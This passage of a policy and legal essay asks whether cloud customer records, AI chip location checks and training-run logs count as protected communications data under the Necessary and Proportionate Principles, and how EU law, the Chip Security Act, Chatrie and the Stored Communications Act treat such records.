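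The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of cloud providers, web hosts and similar firms that would have had to run the checks, objected to the 2024 proposal on different grounds. It argued that verifying foreign customers requires first working out who is foreign, which means collecting information from everyone, and described the approach as "wide dragnets for personal information". It also said the definition of infrastructure was vague enough to cover blogging platforms and virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to keep their browsing private. The coalition emphasized a September 2023 finding by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications that identity checks of this kind were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

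The coalition's members had an obvious interest in avoiding the cost. The coalition contrasted the government's estimate of $39 per check with the $500 to $4,500 that banks reported spending on a review, though a bank's review may well be more thorough than a web host's. The point about collecting everyone's data doesn't depend on these figures, because the proposed rule required providers to collect identity data from all customers but to verify it only for foreign ones. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also doubted the measure. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) criticised the lack of public evidence for the measure and warned that it could look like improper interference with foreign users.

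These objections are much weaker against a scheme with a high compute threshold. Under the 2024 proposal, the student with eight chips would have had to supply every item in the top row of the table, and the provider would have had to keep records for two years if the student were foreign. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would add up the student's chip-hours, as it does for billing, and ask for nothing more. Whether a state may compel even the largest customers to identify themselves is a separate question under the eleventh principle.

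## Do the locations of AI chips count?

The Principles list "location-tracking" and "identifiers of communication equipment" among the things that count as communications. A government file on AI chips could hold a position and a serial number for each chip. These records are probably not Protected Information for chips in large data centres, because the position of those chips reveals nothing about anybody's communications, but they are for a chip in somebody's home. The case for protecting the place from which a customer logs in is stronger than the case for protecting most chip locations.

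### Why a phone's location is sensitive

A mobile phone automatically exchanges signals with nearby masts, even when its owner isn't calling anybody, so the phone company can tell roughly where it is. These location records are sensitive because people carry their phones, and a month of them shows where the owner sleeps, works and worships.

People don't carry AI chips such as H100s around with them. The chips tend to stay where an operator installs them, so a month of location records repeats the same entry, and the people using them may be on another continent. If an official learns that customer A's eight chips are in Finland, the official knows where the provider has a building but nothing about the student using them.

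The phrase about identifiers fits chips a little better. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares checks on chips to the way mobile networks look up a phone's unique number in a register of stolen handsets. But the Principles refer to equipment that somebody used to communicate, and AI chips perform calculations. A supporter of the literal reading could answer that when someone chats with an AI model, the chips that compute the replies are as much a part of the exchange as a handset is. The wording allows this reading, but adopting it would make little difference to privacy, since one chip may serve many people in a day and its serial number doesn't identify any of them.

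### How a server can check where a chip is

Officials want location checks because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but it is a poor way to find smuggled chips because its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals.

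The leading alternative is delay-based verification, also called ping-based verification, which relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works like this:

1. A "landmark" server, whose position the verifier already knows, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which proves that this chip answered and not another one closer by.
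4. The verifier halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200,000 km a second.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore gives

0.005 s × 200,000 km/s = 1,000 km

as the greatest possible distance. Cables don't run straight and equipment adds delays, so the chip is probably much closer. A slow reply proves very little, because a busy network also causes slow replies, but a fast one rules places out. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in mainland China. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta.

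Combining the circles from several servers can narrow the area. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. Advocates of the method often use a figure of about 50 miles (80 km), which would require a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds with a single server. A circle of that radius covers about 20,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Slovenia, so an official couldn't use it to find the street a chip is on.

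A check discloses more than the distance, however. The signature identifies the chip, the server logs the time, and the reply comes from a network address. If the verifier also has a register of chips, it can use the serial number to find the owner. IAPS suggests that such a register might hold each chip's identifier, its buyer and the place or country where it is used.

Whether chip locations count depends largely on what the verifier wants to know. IAPS distinguishes the narrow task of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country from the general task of finding out where it is. For the narrow task, a system could store "not in China" and discard the rest. The general task needs a fuller record and has other uses, such as spotting large clusters and roughly estimating the size of the model in training.

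The October 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared this approach with alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers, told Tavenner that they looked at physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four of their criteria, which were being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise said, however, that pings have serious limitations and inspections would be a useful supplement.

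*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It recommends pings as a first check, with a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. Of the two methods that passed CSET's test, pings are much less intrusive. A ping yields a distance, while an inspector sees the exact address, the room and whoever is working there.

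### What the Chip Security Act would record

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The Commerce Department could accept any of these:

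- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another entity the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The requirement would apply only to chips outside the United States that are designed or marketed for data centres. So the people it affects are abroad, where the Principles still apply. The amendment addresses possible conflicts with foreign privacy law by directing the department to explain how its rules would work in countries that have such laws.

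The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. By July the chip bill was in the Senate managers' package of amendments, according to a report on the *Tech* (2026) page of the Office of Senator Jim Banks, but Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bill and two related chip bills.

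The Semiconductor Industry Association also objected, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

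On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker who had to agree, after House and Senate leaders had decided to include the measures. The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, but as of 4 December the final text had not come out, and the Act's details could still differ from the June amendment.

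### Do the data stay with companies?

CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, supports the bill and argues that fears of government surveillance are unfounded. *The Chip Security Act*, which it published, says that companies would receive the location data, with no live feed to any agency, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

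This description is accurate about one part of the bill but leaves out another. The June amendment would let the Commerce Department itself verify the location and ownership of exported chips and "maintain a record" of each chip's location and current end-user. The department could demand the information for that record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, guarding or exporting the chips. CAIS Action Fund could have known about the record-keeping power, because its page quotes wording that also appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), which already included that power.

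The threshold for notifying the government has also changed. The 2025 draft required a report when a licence holder had "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or the wrong hands. The version that the committee passed, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require companies to report whenever a mechanism "fail[s] to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A long network fault might be enough to trigger a report. The June amendment made this reporting rule optional for the department. Rehman, a blogger who wants tighter controls, would make the government's record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future AI treaty.

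Even if the final law drops the record and the data stay with companies, the matter would not be settled, because under the Principles making a company collect Protected Information is already surveillance. CAIS Action Fund also points out that chip makers already gather more invasive data, including power readings that could reveal training schedules. That is a fair complaint about the industry, but no state ordered that monitoring. It is getting harder to distinguish company monitoring from monitoring ordered by a state. Faisal reports that NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that "neocloud" customers (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

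CAIS Action Fund has a better argument, which is that the location data is coarse. A ping that locates a chip to within 50 miles, with no access to what the chip is computing, would seldom reveal anything private. But whoever checks the ping also needs a record of where the chip should be, and that record will often contain an exact address supplied by the seller or the buyer.

The bill's critics mostly make a different case. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist in Washington, argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer also fears that tracking would expose sensitive sites to attackers. If a chip's location reveals so little about who is using it, any privacy objection to the pings is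 weaker. Hoefer would rather have officials monitor who acquires chips and how they use them, and watch cloud infrastructure more closely. Under the Principles, that monitoring would need far more justification than a ping does.

### Four locations

Customer B's 10,000 chips need a large building and a heavy power supply, which are hard to hide. If the operator has announced the site, or it appears in public planning files, the address is public and isn't protected on its own. The serial numbers of the chips inside aren't public, but a list of them describes an inventory, not a person's communications. If the operator hasn't disclosed the site, its location is a commercial or security secret rather than private information about a person.

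The locations of AI chips are not protected, with one exception. The best argument for protecting them is the pervasive-monitoring clause, because the Commerce Department could follow every exported chip for years. But readings from a fixed rack don't reveal anybody's movements, however long the monitoring lasts. The exception arises because the June amendment does not define "end-user". If the department took the term to include customers who rent chips by the hour, its record would also list those customers, and customer A's entry would be protected for the same reasons as A's billing file.

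The bill excludes chips based on what they were designed or marketed for, not where they are kept, so an H100 in the office of a five-person charity abroad would still need a security mechanism. Such a charity might help asylum seekers and run its own AI model to avoid sending their files to a cloud company. Its staff would use the machine over a network all day, which would make it much more like communication equipment, and the public wouldn't know it exists. On the literal reading, its location would be Protected Information.

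The answer on the purposive reading depends on how much the record contains. A record that places a chip only "within 80 km of this server" reveals nothing in a city of millions. An address with the charity's name beside it shows that a handful of identifiable people run their own AI system, which may suggest that they handle material they don't want to share. An inspector who came to count chips could learn even more. The record is therefore protected on both readings if it includes a name or an address, but a record containing only "not in a restricted country" has a claim to protection only on the literal reading.

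The comparison with a phone works for a personal workstation. The machine is normally at its owner's home, is likely to be on when the owner is working, and replies to pings from the home network address. Even a coarse ping could be revealing, because the reply's address might lead to a subscriber's name, as it did for the Slovenian police in *Benedik*. If the owner emigrates and takes the machine along, the reply times change. IAPS suggests using such a change to detect that a chip has moved, and here it would also show that a person has moved. The location of a personal workstation is Protected Information on both readings.

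Congress is not asking for most of these records, because the June amendment excludes graphics cards that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. It would still cover a hobbyist in Canada with a newly exported H100 at home.

None of these checks locates the person using the chip. The landmark server measures how long a signal takes to travel between it and the chip, but the customer could be anywhere. A Chinese company can rent chips that never leave Malaysia, a gap that the November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close. To locate the user, officials would need something like the IP addresses that cloud providers log at each login.

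Those addresses are protected under both readings, like the rest of a customer's identity data. This applies to the engineers at customer B as well as the student. A VPN can make the student appear to be in the wrong country, but the record is still protected because it is about the student.

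## Do training-run logs count, alone or combined with other records?

Training logs record what chips did, while billing files show who rented them and location checks show where they are. These logs include several kinds of records from different machines and programs, and whether a record counts as Protected Information depends on its kind. Job schedules with people's names in them count on both readings, and so do the code and data that a person uploads. The case for protecting measurements of power and chip activity is much weaker until somebody links them to a name.

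### What is in the log

The least personal measurements are of the whole cluster's power draw and the amount of data its nodes exchange. They reveal no private facts, and it is doubtful that they arise from a person's communications at all. A power meter on the building records only a total for everyone inside. The data exchange is mostly automatic: an engineer at customer B sends one command, and 10,000 chips then pass data back and forth for 90 days with nobody involved. Someone applying the literal reading strictly could still call that traffic B's communication, because it travels over an electronic medium.

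By contrast, a full record of traffic into and out of the cluster would count on either reading, because it is the ordinary communications metadata that the Principles' drafters had in mind. It would show which outside machines the nodes communicated with, when, and how much data passed. One of those machines may be customer A's laptop. Heim and colleagues note that providers meter this traffic and sometimes bill for it.

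Chip-level readings fall in between. A's invoice revealed nothing about A's routine, because A rented the eight chips day and night, but minute-by-minute utilisation reveals more. If the job crashes at 2:10 a.m. and the chips sit idle until A restarts it at 8:40 a.m., that one gap means little, but several over three weeks show roughly when A sleeps. If the readings carry A's account number, they pass the purposive test. The same readings from B's cluster probably don't, because a team on call restarts the job and the gaps don't reflect any one person's routine. Heim and colleagues want providers to set clear rules for handling such measurements, though they call them "essentially metadata", a label that makes no difference to their protection under the Principles.

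The job schedule is the most personal of the technical records. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, typically logs the user, the start and end times, and the number of chips for each job. Dean and Larsen print a sample of the database they propose, where one row shows a user called "rlopez" using 12,400 chip-hours to run a script named evals.py. A few months of such rows would show what rlopez works on, at what hours, and when rlopez goes on leave. The public can't see any of this, so the schedule is protected on both readings, even though it belongs to a company.

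Dean and Larsen would also record which AI agent started a job, if one did. A job that an agent launches at 4 a.m. reveals nothing about when rlopez was awake, and it is only loosely connected to anything rlopez communicated. As agents launch more of the jobs, schedules will reveal less about the lives of the people named in them.

The last layer (code, training data and hyperparameters) is content in the traditional sense. When A uploads a thesis project, the files are A's communication as plainly as an email attachment would be. B's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, are only trade secrets, so they qualify only on the literal reading, and only if a company counts as a person. B's training data may have a much stronger claim, because it can include other people's communications. An AI company can train on its customers' queries, so the proposed database has a column for whether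 it does. A state that obtained a dataset containing those queries would be reading the customers' conversations.

### What an official can learn without the code

Providers normally can't see that last layer, so a regulator would want to know how much the other layers reveal. The 95% accuracy that Heim and colleagues cite comes from classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset of 2022, which contains chip-level readings from more than 3,000 jobs. They also mention similar results based on power draw alone. Among other reservations, they note that the experiments covered only a few hardware configurations and job sizes, and that commercial data centres are likely to vary more.

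Two papers from 2026 address part of this question. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chip's own sensors instead of a probe.

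Both methods need access to individual chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a meter on the whole building would be enough. They cite an accuracy of 98.2% for chip sensors read once a second, but wanted a method that doesn't depend on hardware under the operator's control.

Their method identifies training by the rhythm of its power use. All the chips in a large run calculate at the same time, which raises power use, and then pause to exchange results, which lowers it. This cycle repeats about once a second. Its timing drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, so the software tracks it with a technique borrowed from sonar. Inference has no such rhythm because requests arrive at random and the mix of work changes constantly. When the operator didn't try to hide anything, the method detected at least 96% of training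 runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, and it needed only two meter readings a second.

These numbers come from simulated power data. The meter detects a regular cycle, which other kinds of work can also produce. A day contains 288 five-minute observations, so at a 1% false-alarm rate, a regulator that acted on each one separately would get about three false alarms a day from a data centre that was doing exactly what it had declared. Kimpson and colleagues also tried judging a run on a full day of observations, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1% per run.

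Still, if the result holds up in real buildings, it is good for privacy, because a regulator mainly needs to know whether somebody is training a large model and could learn this from the meter that collects the least personal record in the log. This may not last because, according to Ansari, training and inference are becoming more alike, and classifiers work only while their signatures stay distinct. If the signatures converge, a regulator might need more detailed readings to learn the same thing.

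Detailed power readings can be sensitive on small machines. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, each request to a model starts with a short burst of extra power while the chips process the prompt. In a big data centre, the bursts from thousands of users blur together. On the asylum charity's single office machine, the bursts would stay distinct, and a detailed enough power log would come close to a list of when staff sent requests. That log would be protected under both interpretations, even though it records only power use.

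### A proxy for content, but whose?

EFF and ARTICLE 19 argued that phone metadata can act as a proxy for content. This is partly true of training logs. A classifier's label, such as "training" or "inference", reveals the type of work but little of its content. But the pattern of readings during a run also varies with the size of the model and how engineers divide it among chips, so the readings contain some information about the design. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites a 2022 experiment in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed the layout of the neural network running on it, without access to any files.

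B's training log mostly concerns engineering work, not the private conversations that make phone metadata sensitive. Companies do guard such information closely. When the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. That concern is about trade secrets, which states protect under other laws.

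So B can object to handing over its readings, but on the purposive interpretation these principles are the wrong basis for its objection. A's position is different only because A is one human being, so nearly everything in the log records what A did.

### Hasn't the public seen the figures already?

Information that the public can easily get isn't Protected Information, and outsiders publish a lot about AI companies' computing. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A government might therefore argue that training compute isn't secret.

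The argument fails for individual training runs. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that outside estimates of a model's training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that researchers have no estimate for half of the models they track. With errors that large, outside estimates of B's run of 1.7 × 10^25 operations could range from about 6 × 10^23, far below the EU threshold, to 5 × 10^26, five times the revoked American one.

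Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and some took far fewer. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing this had a competitive downside. If specialists who follow the company kept overestimating the figures, those figures were not readily available to the general public.

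A company can end this protection by publishing the information. McCandlish's statement disclosed that most of the year's models fell below 10^26. On the same day, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that labs rarely share such data. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. The curve is now public, so by itself it is no longer protected on any reading, but the logs behind it remain as inaccessible as before. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) calls for companies to be required to report their training compute publicly, which would make little sense if the public already had the numbers.

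### Many trivial observations

The pervasive-monitoring clause concerns cases where a state gathers many records. The May 2014 text of Necessary and Proportionate states that systematic monitoring or invasive techniques can reveal private information "far in excess of its constituent parts". Surveillance of unprotected information can then become so invasive that it "demands full protection as Protected Information". The 2013 version called only for "strong protection" and did not mention invasive techniques.

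The reasoning comes from *United States v. Maynard* (2010), an American drugs case in which police used a GPS tracker to follow a car used by Antoine Jones for four weeks. The government saw no invasion of privacy, because each journey took place on public roads where anyone could have watched it. A federal appeals court disagreed, and the Principles quote its explanation in a footnote. The court wrote that a single visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but the same visit followed a few weeks later by a trip to a baby supply shop reveals a lot. Someone who knew all of a person's movements could work out whether that person went to church every week, drank heavily or was having an affair.

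The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), where the majority relied on the physical intrusion of attaching a device to the car. In a separate opinion that the Principles also quote, Justice Samuel Alito thought that short-term tracking on public streets was compatible with people's expectations of privacy, but that long-term GPS tracking in investigations of most offences was not. The footnote also cites *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that even public information can belong to a person's private life once the authorities systematically collect it and store it in files.

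The argument from *Maynard* depends on the same person making all of a car's journeys, which vary with what that person is doing and so together reveal how that person lives. Chips often lack this link to one person's activities. Ten years of power-meter readings from a large data centre would be systematic monitoring, but they would show only the building's electricity use. The clause applies only where accumulated records expose something private, so a large quantity of records isn't enough by itself.

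Combining records can reveal facts about a person that usage records alone do not. Suppose a regulator required every provider to send its billing files, chip locations and job logs to one register, sorted by customer. Suppose also that A rents eight chips from one provider for the thesis, logs in to a second every Sunday through a church's account to transcribe sermons, and used a third during a summer job that ended abruptly in July. Each company would know only one unremarkable fact about A, but the register would show where A studies, where A probably worships, and when A lost or left a job. These inferences are close to those listed in *Maynard*, though they don't depend on A's movements.

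Most of these entries already qualify separately because they carry A's name. For A, the clause is therefore useful mainly as an answer to an official who says that each of them is harmless. It makes more difference to records that had only a doubtful claim to protection, such as utilisation readings without a name. Once the register makes it possible to match those readings to A's account, they deserve full protection too.

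For B, the same register would combine the company's total compute, its sites and the timing of its experiments. A rival could use that to predict when B's next model was coming. Here too the combined records reveal far more than the separate ones, but they reveal a business plan, and the clause is about private information. The register could, however, reveal private information about B's employees. If rlopez stops appearing in B's job logs in March and appears in a competitor's in October, the register has recorded a change of employer and a gap of several months, which might have been parental leave, an illness or a dispute.

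The regulator could avoid most of this harm because it doesn't need the details that cause it. It could count operations without the employees' names in B's entries. It could also exclude A by having providers report only customers who used at least 10^23 operations with them, which is more than 30 times A's usage. Any customer who reached the EU threshold of 10^25 operations using up to 100 providers would still appear in at least one provider's report.

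### Can a record leave the category?

A state could go further and ask only for records already stripped of private content. Published aggregates are the simplest case. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish such a breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks. A statement that 19% of a company's compute went to serving customers, a figure from their example, is public and concerns nobody in particular, so it isn't protected on either reading. They would also have companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects, which requires more care because only two or three people may work on a project. Publishing the totals doesn't release the underlying database.

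Replacing names with codes is much less reliable. Heim and colleagues mention that Google and Alibaba have released data about jobs on their own clusters, which researchers can use to develop classifiers. Suppose a similar file lists A as "user 5521", who started a job on eight chips at 14:07 on a Tuesday and kept them for 21 days. Very few customers will have started an eight-chip job in that minute, so anyone holding the provider's billing records could identify user 5521 almost immediately. A state that has those records, or can demand them, should treat the coded file as Protected Information. A researcher who cannot get them might reasonably treat it as anonymous, although on the literal reading it still arises from A's activity.

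Confidential computing is meant to keep the sensitive record under the customer's control. Chips such as the H100 contain a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area whose contents the cloud provider can't read. These chips can also sign a statement about the program they are running. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use this to prove a particular property of a job to a provider or regulator while sharing only the result, though they expected this to need more technical development.

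A zero-knowledge proof is a related cryptographic tool that lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a training run, the statement might be "this job used fewer than 10^25 operations". Ansari describes FlexHEG, a proposed hardware design that could provide similar assurances. It would count operations on the chip and could support "negative claims", meaning proof that certain operations did not take place. FlexHEG is at an early design stage, so no government could rely on it yet.

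If such a system worked, the regulator would receive only a yes or no on whether each customer had passed the limit. A "no" for customer A reveals nothing private, and a hundred months of the same answer reveal nothing more, so the pervasive-monitoring clause wouldn't apply. The purposive reading would not protect this record. The literal reading would still protect it as long as it names A and isn't public.

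It is harder to decide whether the check itself is surveillance of the log. Privacy International and its partners were concerned with data that a state had collected or controlled, whereas here the log never leaves the customer. That probably makes the intrusion much smaller, but a state that orders the check is still having protected records analysed for its own purposes.

A cryptographic proof that discloses just whether a customer passed a compute limit protects the rest of the log only if the law fixes that limit in advance. Otherwise, a regulator could choose a new limit for each question. The range from 10^20 to 10^26 operations spans about 20 doublings, so five yes-or-no questions would be enough to find any customer's total in that range to within a factor of two.

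## Does binding law treat these records the same way?

Binding law usually sorts records into kinds and protects some better than others, whereas the Principles give one high level of protection to everything in their single category. American law matters most here because it governs the largest cloud companies. Oddly, it lets an investigator get a customer's name, card number and IP address more easily than the readings from the customer's chips.

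### Europe

European law comes closest to the Principles on the question of when surveillance begins. In *S and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that a public authority affects someone's private life just by storing their personal data, whether or not it ever uses the data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that making companies keep communications data in case the authorities wanted it later was a "particularly serious interference" with privacy. The legal analysis by Necessary and Proportionate relies on both cases. A rule that made cloud providers keep login records for a regulator would be open to the same objection.

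The law is less clear on whether content ranks above metadata. The Strasbourg court has ranked content higher, but EFF and ARTICLE 19 read *Digital Rights Ireland* as rejecting that ranking under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They wrote within weeks of the judgment and had wanted that result. European courts have since decided more cases about communications data, so this reading is a poor guide to the current rule.

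The ranking may not matter much for customer A, the student, because the EU Charter separately protects all personal data. A's invoice names A, so it is protected as personal data whether or not renting a chip counts as communicating. EFF and ARTICLE 19 think this right should also cover metadata and subscriber details, but they complain that human rights law and data protection law can protect the same item in very different ways, with different exceptions.

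Data protection law protects people, so it gives Customer B, a company, less protection. It covers the engineers named in B's account file and job logs, but not B's chip totals or the address of its data centre. To keep those from competitors, B has to rely on trade-secret rules.

### The US Constitution after *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for a search to be reasonable. It doesn't restrict an inquiry that isn't a "search", so a customer may have no constitutional protection for some kinds of records.

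The third-party doctrine puts many business records in that position. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cancelled cheques and deposit slips. He had given them to the bank voluntarily, bank employees saw them in the ordinary course of business, and he took the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to dialled phone numbers. In 2008 a federal appeals court extended it to the addresses on emails and the IP addresses of websites a person visits. Under these cases alone, A could not object if police took the whole account file without a warrant.

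*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the first big exception. The police had obtained a week of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining them was a search because location records reveal far more than bank slips or phone numbers, and because people can hardly live without a phone and so don't "share" these records in any normal sense.

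The U.S. Supreme Court widened the exception in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police with no suspect got a warrant that made Google look through its users' stored locations for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google supplied data on 19 unnamed users, then further data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Six of the nine justices found that this was a search, rejecting the government's argument that it was not because two hours of data reveal little and Chatrie had chosen to switch the location service on. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

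Some of the majority's reasoning resembles the argument for a single category of protected information. Once the Constitution protects a kind of information, the amount officers obtain doesn't matter. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. Protection also can't depend on what officers find, since they can't know that beforehand. For similar reasons, the Principles caution against sorting information case by case.

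But the Court still treats different kinds of records differently. It kept *Carpenter*'s distinction between location data and bank records and gave weight to whether people regard a record as their own. Google's users treated their location history as a personal journal, much like the emails, documents and photographs they keep on the company's servers.

A's code and thesis data fit that description well because they are documents merely stored on somebody else's machine. A's card details and invoices look much more like the bank slips in *Miller*.

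Chip readings are harder to classify. The provider collects them for its own business, but that probably doesn't rule out protection, because phone companies used mast records to find weak spots in their networks and *Carpenter* protected those records. Cloud customers also look at their chip readings, as Google's users looked at their timelines. But a utilisation graph is far less revealing than a record of a person's movements, and people don't need to use eight H100s to take part in modern life. A would probably lose the argument over the readings, at least under the reasoning the Court has used so far.

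It is uncertain how far *Chatrie* reaches. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the outcome, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine a "quiet burial" for anything people share through smartphone apps. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a commentary from the University of North Carolina's NC Criminal Law, concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information. The doctrine was still in use shortly before *Chatrie*. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to a 2025 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

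The location of a chip matters under these cases only if it reveals something about a person or a home. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited an earlier ruling that using even a simple radio beeper can be a search if it shows whether an object is inside a private house at a particular time. A location check on a hobbyist's H100 at home might show this, but checks on racks in a commercial data centre would not.

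### The Stored Communications Act

Congress partly filled the gap left by the third-party doctrine with the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which protects customers' communications and records but also gives the government ways to obtain them. The Act's scope depends largely on who holds the data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*. One of the two types of company it covers is a "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines as providing the public with "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. That definition reasonably describes renting out H100s, and it fits cloud computing better than the Principles' definition does because nobody has to show that a training run is a communication.

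The rules on compelled disclosure, in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, separate contents from other records and then pick out a short list of subscriber details that are easier to get. For compute, the result is roughly this:

| Record | Under the Principles | Least an investigator needs under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, card number, IP address, session times | Protected on both readings | A subpoena |
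| Number of chips, utilisation readings | Arguable; stronger with a person's name attached | A court order |
| An individual's code and data | Protected on both readings | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order if the customer is told first |
| Job logs on an AI company's own cluster | Protected on both readings where they name employees | The Act does not apply |
| Location of an exported chip, held by its maker or seller | Usually not protected | The Act does not apply |

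The first two rows are nearly upside down, if the aim is to protect people. An agency can issue a subpoena itself where a statute lets it, and with one it can learn who A is, how A pays and which network address A used. To get A's chip readings, it must give a court specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that they are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. (The list of easy items also includes "types of service utilized", so an agency might learn that A rents AI chips, but it doesn't obviously cover how many or how busy they are.)

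An AI regulator might want to know whether customer B has passed 10^25 operations when nobody suspects a crime. It can't get the court order, because there is no criminal investigation. If it has subpoena powers, it can demand the names and payment details, which are of little use here, but probably not the chip count it needs. To get that, it would have to obtain B's consent or persuade Congress to pass a new law.

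The protection for contents covers material that a customer sends to the provider for storage or processing, and also material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. On a natural reading, that could include the trained model, since the provider's chips made it from the customer's code and data.

This protection, however, applies only if the provider isn't authorised to look at the contents for any purpose other than storing or processing them. An ordinary cloud provider meets that condition. An AI company that trains on its users' queries might not, so a chatbot user who agreed to let the company train on a conversation may have weakened the transcript's statutory protection. The Constitution might still protect the transcript after *Chatrie*, but none of the cases described here settled that.

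### What a provider may volunteer

The Act also restricts what a provider can hand over without being asked, and here it agrees with the Principles more than its treatment of names would suggest. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), a company that offers remote computing to the public may not knowingly give customer records to a government body. The ban covers names and chip readings alike. It has exceptions, including:

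- the legal process described above
- the customer's consent
- disclosures that are necessary to provide the service or protect the provider's property
- emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury

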